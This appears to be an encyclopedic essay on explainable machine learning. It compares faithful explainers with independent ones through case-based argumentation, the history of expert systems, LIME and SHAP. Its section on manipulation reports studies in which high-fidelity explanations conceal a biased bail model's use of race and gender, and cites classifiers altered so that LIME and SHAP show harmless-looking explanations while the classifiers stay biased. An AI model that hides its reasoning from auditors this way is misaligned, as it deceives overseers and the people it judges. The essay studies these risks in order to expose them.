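# Must an explanation method follow the machine learning model it explains? Independent explainers and the value of disagreement

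## What does it mean for an explainer to disagree with a model?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Developers build a classifier by giving a learning algorithm a set of past cases, called the training data, instead of writing the rules by hand. Each past case has features, which are recorded facts such as the applicant's income, and a label, which is the outcome of that case. The algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels reasonably well. The trained model can then classify cases that have no label.

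People who receive a model's output often cannot see how the model reached it. Some models are too complex for their users to follow, and others might be easy to follow if their owners did not keep them secret (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023, *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*). An explainer is a second method that produces an explanation of the model's decision. Many explainers are post hoc, which means that they are applied after the model has been trained. They may explain one decision or the model as a whole.

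Researchers disagree about how closely this second method has to follow the model. Some hold that an explanation must accurately represent the model's behaviour, because people use it as evidence of why the model did what it did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defends that requirement for most uses of explanations. Others hold that an explainer may reason independently, from the training data or domain knowledge, and show what would justify the decision, as *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) proposes. An independent explainer can support an outcome that the model did not produce, and much of the dispute is about whether that mismatch is a defect or useful information.

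### Access and accommodation

An explainer's access to a model is easily confused with its accommodation of the model. Access is whether the method uses the model's internal workings or only its inputs and outputs. Accommodation is whether the designers built the method to follow the model's logic or reproduce its outputs. A method with no access to the internals can still accommodate the model as far as it is able.

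TREPAN, the algorithm for neural networks in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), is an early example. It queries the network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features. The tree is meant to approximate what the network computes, and Craven and Shavlik judged it partly by how well it matched. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) described a family of such explainers, which treat the opaque model as an oracle that can supply unlimited training data. The hope is that a readable system trained on enough of the model's outputs will describe the model well.

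LIME, one of the best-known explainers, does something similar for a single decision. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man whose loan application a model has refused. LIME builds a linear model, which adds up weighted features and would also have refused him. It then reports the weights as the explanation. LIME still accommodates the original model, but only for cases close to this one, so the weights may not hold for the next applicant.

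Prakken and Ratsma's method also has no access to the model's internals, but it does not imitate the model's reasoning. It needs the training data, the model's output for the case being explained, and knowledge of which outcome each feature favours. The training data serve as a case base of past decisions. To explain the new case, called the focus case, the method looks for precedents, which are past cases it can cite for an outcome, and tests them in an argument game modelled on how lawyers dispute precedents. The model's output determines which outcome the explainer defends, but everything offered in defence comes from the past cases.

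### Fidelity, faithfulness and justification

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explainer gives the same output as the model. A decision tree that matches a network on 95 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 95 per cent. This measure requires an explainer that predicts an output for each input, which a bare list of important features does not do. For such cases, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, report a workaround in which researchers show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict what the model did.

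Faithfulness is a stricter demand than fidelity. It is how accurately an explanation describes the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income above 35,000, and an explainer's rule is to approve everyone with debts below 15,000. If the same applicants meet both conditions, the model and the rule give identical answers, but the rule is still a false account of how the model decides.

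Inferring faithfulness from fidelity therefore requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research relies on this assumption. The income and debt rules are a counterexample to half of it, because they make the same predictions by different reasoning. The other half is much safer, since identical reasoning on an identical input should give an identical output. So even defenders of independent explainers have to concede that when an explainer's own reasoning leads to a different outcome from the model's, that reasoning cannot correctly describe what the model did.

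Even people who want explanations to be faithful have no single test for faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency tests whether the model's output holds up when it is given only the features that the explanation cites. Comprehensiveness tests whether support for that output falls when those features are deleted. Suppose a model refuses anyone with high debt or a short work history, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only the debt does well on sufficiency, because debt alone is enough for a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant without it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, which test matters more depends on what the explanation is for.

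An explanation can also be perfectly faithful to an unreliable model, because faithfulness concerns only how accurately the explanation describes the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish it from reliability, which compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world.

A justification consists of reasons that would support a decision, whether or not the model used them. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish by purpose between explanations, which describe how a decision came about, and justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. Babic and colleagues separate the two using a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If a loan officer turns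 a man away out of dislike, but the man's debts would have warranted a refusal anyway, the debts justify a decision that the dislike explains. Peters and colleagues use "justification" more narrowly, for explanations from methods that do not access the model. This usage fits TREPAN and LIME awkwardly, because both aim to describe the model without using its internals.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender records three features: income and debt, both in thousands, and years employed. Higher income, lower debt and longer employment all favour approval.

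| Case | Income | Debt | Years employed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (past case) | 40 | 10 | 5 | Approval |
| B (past case) | 30 | 20 | 1 | Refusal |
| C (new applicant) | 45 | 8 | 6 | Refusal by the model |
| D (new applicant) | 42 | 15 | 4 | Approval by the model |
| G (past case, added later) | 50 | 5 | 8 | Refusal |

We first consider a case base that contains only A and B, without G. Applicant C earns more than A did, owes less and has worked for longer. If A was good enough for a loan, C should be too. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, and the philosopher John Horty turned it into a formal theory of how precedents constrain later decisions. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the following rule: for an outcome s, x ≤ₛ y means that case y is at least as strong as case x for s on every feature, and a case base forces s for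 y if it contains a past case x with outcome s such that x ≤ₛ y. A therefore forces approval for C. B does not force refusal, because C is stronger for approval than B on all three features.

But the model refused C. Ordinary training does not require a classifier to be consistent with comparisons between individual past cases, so this can happen even when A was in the training data. C is an *opposite-forced* case, meaning that the precedents support only the outcome that the model did not give. Prakken and Ratsma's method has no case to cite in defence of the refusal. It can cite a past case only if that case had the same outcome and the new case is at least as strong for that outcome on one or more features. B is the only refused case, and C is weaker for refusal than B on all three features. With a larger case base the method might find a refusal to cite, but accepting its argument would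 still mean accepting a decision that contradicts A.

Applicant D earns slightly more than A but owes more and has worked for a year less, so A does not force approval. D is also better off than B on every feature, so B does not force refusal. The model approved D, and the precedents neither contradict the approval nor support it, which makes D a *neither-forced* case. To apply A's approval to D, someone would have to believe that 2,000 more in income makes up for 5,000 more in debt and a year less in work. The explainer can present this assumption to a loan officer, who can consider it and may well reject it.

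Peters and colleagues returned to such gaps in 2026 in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, which tests whether precedents could replace the model altogether. The paper calls a failure to justify either outcome informative, because it signals that precedent cannot ground the decision. More data will not remove every such gap. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case base complete if it forces an outcome for every possible case, and they prove that no finite case base is complete for their own example, which uses a person's age and number of prior offences. The same argument applies to loans if incomes and debts have no upper limit. An applicant could always earn more than everyone who was refused and owe more than everyone who was approved, as D does, and the precedents would then force neither outcome.

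Adding G makes the case base inconsistent. The lender refused G but approved A, although G was stronger on every feature. A case base is inconsistent when one case is at least as strong for an outcome as another case that received it, yet got the opposite outcome. Here, A's approval implies that G should have been approved, and G's refusal implies that A should have been refused. Someone may have entered the wrong label, or the lender may have known something about G that the three features leave out.

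C is weaker than G on every feature, so if G was not good enough, C is not either. G therefore forces refusal for C while A still forces approval, which makes C a *both-forced* case. Precedent now supports approving C as well as the model's decision to refuse. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a case base is inconsistent exactly when some possible case has both outcomes forced, so a both-forced case always means that some past decisions contradict each other. An opposite-forced case can occur without such a contradiction. C was opposite-forced when the case base held only A and B, which are consistent with each other.

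G also changes D's position. D earns less than G, owes more and has worked for fewer years, so G forces refusal for D, and still no precedent forces approval. D has moved from neither-forced to opposite-forced, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Van Woerkom and colleagues show that adding a past case to the case base can create forced outcomes but never remove them. The kind of disagreement therefore depends on the case base as well as the focus case, so a lender that keeps a different selection of its records may get a different answer.

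All three kinds count as disagreement cases, and a fidelity score would count each as the same miss. None of them alone shows whether the explainer or the model is wrong. The forcing rule assumes that each feature favours the same outcome whatever the values of the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a standard counterexample in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together are a reason to go. If income, debt and employment interacted in that way, A might have no bearing on C, and the explainer would be wrong. Prakken and Ratsma accept that possibility, but add that the model may equally be wrong, since trained models are rarely right every time.

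### Disagreement between two explainers

The word "disagreement" has another established use in this field. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) use it for cases where two explainers give conflicting accounts of the same prediction by the same model. They interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with methods such as LIME and SHAP (SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features), and 21 said they had often met such conflicts. For most of them, a conflict meant that the explainers picked different top features, ranked those features differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a loan refusal where one explainer showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

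Krishna and colleagues measure the first sort of conflict by the overlap between two lists of top features. If one explainer names debt and income as the two main factors in C's refusal, and another names debt and years employed, the lists share one of two features, so the agreement is 0.5. Such conflicts often have no obvious resolution. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists conflicting pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

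In that situation, both explainers start from the model's output but give different accounts of what produced it, so at least one may be unfaithful. A disagreement case concerns the output itself. Even if LIME and SHAP agreed completely on which features led the model to refuse C, A would still be a precedent for approving the loan.

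## How did the dispute begin with expert systems?

The dispute over whether an explainer may depart from the system it explains goes back to expert systems, programs that advise people in a narrow field such as the treatment of infections. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built these programs by writing down specialists' knowledge, usually as if-then rules. People could read the rules, so the obvious way to explain a piece of advice was to print the rules that had produced it.

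### Replaying the rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a treatment. According to Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, many regard it as the first expert system with a real explanation facility. MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude an identity, then tried to establish their conditions by using further rules or asking the doctor. It recorded every goal, the rules it tried for that goal and whether each succeeded.

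Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a MYCIN consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN has established that an organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. If the organism has those three properties and the infection did not start in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next goal up, which is to identify the organism, and the rule that leads there. The doctor can also type HOW to see where an earlier finding came from. In this case, MYCIN had used another rule to infer the oxygen finding,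 and the doctor had supplied the staining result.

MYCIN generated these answers from the rules themselves. Each rule combined functions from a library of 60, and each function had an English template, so a developer who built a new rule from these functions did not have to write an explanation for it. The explanation could hardly differ from what the program did, because it was a translation of what the program had run.

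But an accurate translation could still be hard to use. Lacave and Diez point out that users might not follow how the rules linked together, and a long chain of rules rarely made a coherent argument. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found further problems in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Digitalis is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one, so the program lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to it. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the trace showed that the program had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was record-keeping that a doctor would do without thinking. The trace did not make clear that the program was about to cut the dose, or include a medical reason for doing so.

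In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One thought its target for the amount of drug in the body seemed low and wanted to know how the program calculated it. Translating the code could answer that question. Another asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He did not formally analyze the recordings. They show that medical users wanted reasons as well as methods, but not how often they wanted each.

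### Recording why the program was written that way

Swartout argued that the reasons were missing because the program could run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe that includes baking powder without knowing what baking powder does. A programmer may know why low potassium calls for less digitalis but put only the instruction into the code.

His system, XPLAIN, keeps the reasons by having an automatic programmer write the advisor. The automatic programmer starts with two bodies of knowledge, which Swartout calls the domain model and the domain principles. The domain model contains facts about causes. For example, low blood potassium, high blood calcium and too much digitalis each make parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles contain methods. One is that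 if a finding makes a drug's harmful effect worse, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose when it is present.

The automatic programmer begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. For that goal, it searches the domain model for any finding that causes the same danger as the drug. Low potassium and high calcium both match. For each match, it fills in the principle's template to produce a step that checks the level and reduces the dose if necessary. It keeps breaking down goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication, and it stores the whole tree of goals. When the finished advisor prompts for a patient's potassium level and the doctor asks why, XPLAIN finds the principle that put this step into the program and prints the causal facts that matched it, followed by the resulting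 instruction to reduce the dose.

The advisor does not use those causal facts when it calculates a dose, so the answer includes information that no trace of the calculation could. But the automatic programmer used them to write the step, so they also correctly explain why the step is there. XPLAIN therefore justifies the step without giving up accommodation.

### Why fidelity became a requirement

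The simplest alternative was canned text, explanations that a programmer wrote in advance and attached to parts of the code. Swartout objected that someone could change the code without changing the text, so that the explanation described a program that no longer existed. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, adds an argument about trust. Expert systems rely on rules of thumb that work for most cases but may fail in unusual ones. A doctor who doubts the advice needs to see the method and the reasons for it, partly to judge whether this patient is an exception. An explanation based on a different method would be a poor guide to where the system's own method fails.

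Swartout and his colleagues developed the approach into Explainable Expert Systems, a framework for building such programs. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985) describes the framework's aim as capturing the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design, to improve explanations and make the system easier to maintain. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists nine requirements drawn from this work and puts fidelity first, meaning that an explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. This is closer to what machine learning researchers now call faithfulness than to a rate of matching outputs. To achieve fidelity, the paper requires the explainer to draw its text directly from the knowledge the system used to solve the problem.

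This requirement still let the explainer choose what to include. One program built with the framework gave advice on programming style. When it recommended replacing one command with another, the two might differ in many ways, but the explanation mentioned only the difference that affected how easy the code would be to maintain. Moore and Paris based their requirements on studies of how people explain things and on their own experience building systems. They did not test whether users trusted faithful explanations more than unfaithful ones.

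Few developers adopted the framework. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) suggests that it required too much work, since developers had to write down abstract knowledge that did not help with the system's main task of solving problems.

### Reconstructing an explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, made the same complaint about traces, arguing that these suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. But they concluded that explaining should be treated as a separate problem, because a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows, from the line of explanation, which the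 explainer constructs afterwards.

Their prototype, REX, left the expert system unchanged. According to Lacave and Diez, the expert system first produces a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones to pass on. The explainer then searches its own store of knowledge about the field for concepts that justify those clues, and another component turns the result into English. Barzilay and colleagues describe the explainer as building a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion that the expert system has already reached. This chain may differ from the expert system's own reasoning.

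Kühn and Birk report in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993) that REX can couple the explanation to the trace more or less tightly, to suit different audiences. The more clues the filter lets through, the more closely the explanation has to follow what the system did. If it lets through very few, the two may have little in common except the conclusion.

Wick defends this freedom by comparing it with how human experts explain their decisions. Experts often remember only part of how they solved a problem, and they fill the gaps with related knowledge, such as material from textbooks. He suggests that this may be one reason why human explanations are so good. But an expert who fills gaps this way can also give a tidy account of reasoning that never took place, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that reconstruction produces clear explanations than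 that it produces true ones.

The idea was controversial at first. Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation should be a main task of an expert system, alongside solving the problem. By 1993, most participants at a similar workshop agreed that it should, and Wick lists the growing acceptance of reconstruction among that workshop's main trends.

### A worked example

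Kühn and Birk took reconstruction to its limit with RIETO, a program that explains plans without using any information about how the planner arrived at them. The plans are for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal while a tool cuts it. Each plan lists a series of cuts and specifies the cutting tool, speed and feed (how far the tool advances per rotation) for each. RIETO uses only the job description, the finished plan and a knowledge base of rules collected from textbooks, past cases and experts.

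In their sample session, a user selects the second cut, where the plan specifies a cutting insert of size 15, and asks why. RIETO chooses its answer in four steps:

1. It collects every rule that reaches a conclusion about insert size, including rules that recommend other sizes.
2. It keeps the rules whose conditions this job meets.
3. It keeps the rules whose conclusions agree with the plan. A rule has to fit the plan as a whole. If a rule called for a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8, and the plan had a speed of 500 and a feed of 1, RIETO would not use the rule to defend the speed.
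4. It chooses the rule that fits the case most specifically.

The answer is a rule that recommends a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. The user asks for the reason behind the rule and then for its source, which is a basic textbook on lathe work. RIETO never checks whether the planner used this rule.

RIETO can also fail to support the plan. If no rules remain after the second step, it reports that it cannot give an explanation, much as precedents may force neither outcome for a loan applicant. If some rules remain after the second step but none remain after the third, it reports that it cannot justify the plan's value and lists the rules that favour a different value. This is close to an opposite-forced case, and RIETO presents it to the user as a criticism of the plan.

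### What each kind of explanation can hide

Kühn and Birk ask whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They accept the objection for developers, who need a trace to check that the system applies its knowledge correctly. But they argue that end users mainly want to know whether the solution is any good. In their view, these users care more about how far the plan and the explainer's preferred solution each are from the best possible solution than about how far they are from each other. Kühn and Birk also expect the explainer's preferred solution to be better than the plan, because the explainer can apply all the relevant knowledge to one detail, while the planner probably had to ignore some of it to finish at all.

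They do not test that expectation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The planner and the explainer share a knowledge base, so if a textbook rule is wrong, the explainer may justify the planner's mistake. RIETO's third step also favours the plan, as Kühn and Birk acknowledge. If one applicable rule supports the plan's value and five oppose it, a user who asks why sees only the supporting rule. To find the opposing rules, the user has to propose an alternative value or request everything the system has on the subject.

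Users also don't divide neatly into developers who want methods and end users who want reasons. The person who questioned the digitalis target in Swartout's trial was a medical user asking about the method. Suppose a programming error made the advisor cut every dose by a third, and the first patient had low potassium. A reconstructive explainer could cite the potassium, which is a good reason for a lower dose, and the doctor would have no warning that the next patient would be given too little. A trace would show that the cut had nothing to do with potassium. The reconstructive explainer would expose the error only when a patient had no reason for a reduction and it found nothing to support the lower dose.

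A trace has the opposite weakness. If a specialist supplied a bad rule, the trace reproduces it accurately, and only a reader who already knows the rule is wrong will notice. Wick suggested that reconstruction could help here, especially where a system had learned its rules from experience. An explainer that tried to justify those rules from other knowledge might find exceptions that the learning system had missed. He did not test this idea, but it is an early version of the argument that a mismatch between explainer and system can be useful.

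Barzilay and colleagues looked for a compromise. They objected that REX has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to explain it. In their design, a communication specialist defines a separate set of concepts for explanations, and the expert system fills them in as it reasons. Their security adviser uses a relation that links a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places it protects and the kinds of damage that would defeat it. Its explanations use a simpler relation between a defence and the damage it prevents. Users therefore get a simplified explanation that still comes from the reasoning behind the advice.

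### When there are no rules to replay

All these designs relied on knowledge that someone had put into readable form. A neural network has no readable rules. Its trace is a long series of arithmetic operations, and printing it would describe the computation exactly without helping a loan officer understand why a loan was refused. XPLAIN's solution does not work for a network either, because nobody derived the network's numerical settings from principles of lending. Moore and Paris could build fidelity into a system by drawing explanations from the knowledge it used, whereas a method such as TREPAN only approximates the network.

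Reconstruction is also harder with a network, which has few readable intermediate steps to use as clues and no textbook rules. An explainer that works as RIETO did still has the input and the output but needs another source of reasons, such as the training data that case-based explainers use.

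## Why should an explanation follow the model's own logic?

Many researchers hold that an explainer should follow a neural network's reasoning as closely as possible, even though it can usually only approximate it. They argue that people need to know what a model does in order to correct or audit it, and that a convincing but inaccurate explanation may lead them to trust a model they should not. They add that an explainer that is free to depart from the model can make a biased decision seem justified.

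### Finding a model's faults

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), LIME's developers Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The model got two wrong, labelling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the regions that led to each prediction, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from seeing the pictures a second time.

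An explainer that used knowledge of animals might have pointed to the ears and muzzle in the eight pictures the model got right. Those are good reasons to call an animal a wolf, but the students would have learned nothing about the snow from them.

Accuracy scores can miss such faults too. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. It relied partly on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the original test (89 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69 per cent), so a developer who chose between the two by test accuracy would have picked the one that generalised less well.

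Developers can also test an explanation that makes a claim about the model. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, checked an account of a model that predicts risk from images of bowel cancer tissue. According to this account, which they drew from the developers' published analyses, well-organised tissue and immune cells lower the model's risk score, while tumour invading fat raises it. They moved a small window across the images to bring each feature into view. The score rose with fat cells, as predicted, but in their examples it also rose with healthy glands and immune cells, contrary to the account. The model's scores could not have refuted a purely medical justification, because it would not have predicted how the model behaves.

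### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a strange one would at least make the judge cautious.

The judge cannot detect the problem by reading the explanation more carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure how plausible an explanation seems.

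An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject predictions when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted text played no part in the predictions. The example also supports the view that an explainer need not follow the model's logic, since an unfaithful one could help users decide whether to accept a prediction, even though it would be useless for repairing the model.

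In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness before any other quality, because an unfaithful explanation can lead users to trust a system without good reason or to reject a good one. They add that developers can do this without involving users. The check is difficult because established measures of faithfulness can conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these measures can also vary across tasks and models.

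### Respectable reasons for a biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether explanations could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use or avoid. Race and gender topped the list of facts to avoid, while earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the list of facts to use.

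They then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants directly. They also wrote three explanations, each a simpler set of rules that closely matched the model's outputs. In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

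| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the differences are very large. The students' written comments also suggest that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

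The misleading explanations could match the model so well because other facts about a defendant help predict race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead, because it may replace the prohibited feature with an acceptable one that always matches it.

The researchers designed these explanations to reproduce the model's outputs, so they were not independent in the sense used here. The experiment shows that matching outputs is a weak safeguard, and an independent explainer lacks even that. An independent explainer could also mislead without anyone intending it to. If a case base records jail terms and missed court dates but not race, no argument from its precedents can mention race, even if the model used it.

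A dishonest provider can also choose among explanations that are all technically correct. A counterfactual explanation lists changes to a case that would reverse the model's decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares the results of several counterfactual algorithms for one refused credit applicant. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account entry, another only "other investments", and a third all 14 features, including sex. A lender with a discriminatory model could pick an algorithm that left sex out.

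Faithful explanations would make this kind of concealment harder, but they cannot replace a direct test for bias. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) altered the training of a legal classifier to reduce stereotyping. Differences between demographic groups did not shrink, yet the explanations became less faithful on the sufficiency measure in all five training runs. An auditor who inferred a change in fairness from the change in explanations would have been wrong.

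### How LIME follows a model

LIME builds accommodation into its objective. Because its simple model stands in for the complex one only near a single case, researchers call it a local surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models, such as linear ones. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, the penalty is zero if g uses no more than a set number of features and infinite if it uses more. They calculate the mismatch as:

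L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME gets the cases z by making many altered copies of x, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. The simplified version z′ records only which components are still present. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies it by πₓ(z), a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like x. It then adds up the results. The surrogate therefore has to match the model closely on copies similar to x but can do badly on less similar ones.

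The model in the earlier example refuses anyone with high debt or a short work history, and the applicant has both. It outputs 1 (refusal) for the real applicant and for a copy with only one of the two problems, and 0 (approval) for a copy with neither. If LIME gives the real applicant a weight of 1 and each copy with one problem a weight of 0.5, the best linear surrogate has a coefficient of 0.6 for each problem. It therefore scores the real applicant 1.2 and a copy with one problem 0.6. A surrogate of this form always scores the copy with neither problem 0, so that copy doesn't affect the fit.

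If any score above 0.5 counts as a refusal, the surrogate matches the model in all four cases. But the model applies two separate tests, either of which is enough for a refusal, while the surrogate adds up points. An applicant who saw only the two equal weights might think that paying off the debt would remove half the case against him, but the model would still refuse him.

LIME cannot detect this difference in reasoning, because it uses only the model's outputs. Any two models that give the same outputs on all the altered copies will get the same explanation, however differently they work. Still, altered copies are a tougher test than real cases alone. The income rule and the debt rule described earlier agree only because the same applicants happen to satisfy both. A method that varies income and debt separately would soon find a case where the two rules disagree.

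Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any prediction, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. This is good evidence that LIME can find which features matter, but weaker evidence that it shows how the model combines them. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate where a model is very irregular, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits. LIME also tests the model on artificial copies of real cases, so a model that could recognise the copies might behave well on them and still discriminate against real people. Goethals and colleagues cite work that altered biased classifiers so that LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations while the classifiers stayed biased.

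### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP's rule for dividing credit among the features is the Shapley value. SHAP reveals a case's features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, S is the set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Calculating v(S) in SHAP requires an assumption about the remaining features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling them in. The interventional method chooses their values without regard to the known features, which breaks any correlation between the two groups. The observational method uses values that usually occur with the known ones.

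Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone and gives 10 points for each standard deviation above average. It does not use the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Both features follow a normal distribution. One applicant is one standard deviation below average on both, so the model's score is −10.

On the interventional reading, knowing only the neighbourhood leaves the expected score at 0, because the model does not use it. Revealing income moves the score to −10, whether it is revealed before or after the neighbourhood. Income therefore gets −10 and the neighbourhood gets 0.

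On the observational reading, someone from a neighbourhood one standard deviation below average probably has an income about 0.8 standard deviations below average, so the expected score given the neighbourhood alone is −8. Revealing the person's income then lowers the expected score by only 2 more.

| Order of revealing, observational reading | Credit to income | Credit to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
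| Income first | −10 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood first | −2 | −8 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −6 | −4 |

Both readings divide up the same −10. The interventional one is true to the model, and the observational one is true to the data, where poorer neighbourhoods are associated with lower scores. But an applicant who moved house because of the −4 would still get the same score.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicted deaths within five years from health survey data. The model did not use body mass index, but the observational method assigned it importance because body mass index correlates with other features, such as waist size. They also trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional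 ranking. This result is close to guaranteed because, in a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in score from setting that feature to its average.

The observational method did better on a question about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational method found more of the 40 than the interventional method because it also gave credit to the other genes in each group. When they switched to a model that spread weight across correlated genes, the interventional method did about as well. This took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. Researchers who want an explanation to reflect the data can therefore sometimes change the model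 and keep the explanation faithful to it.

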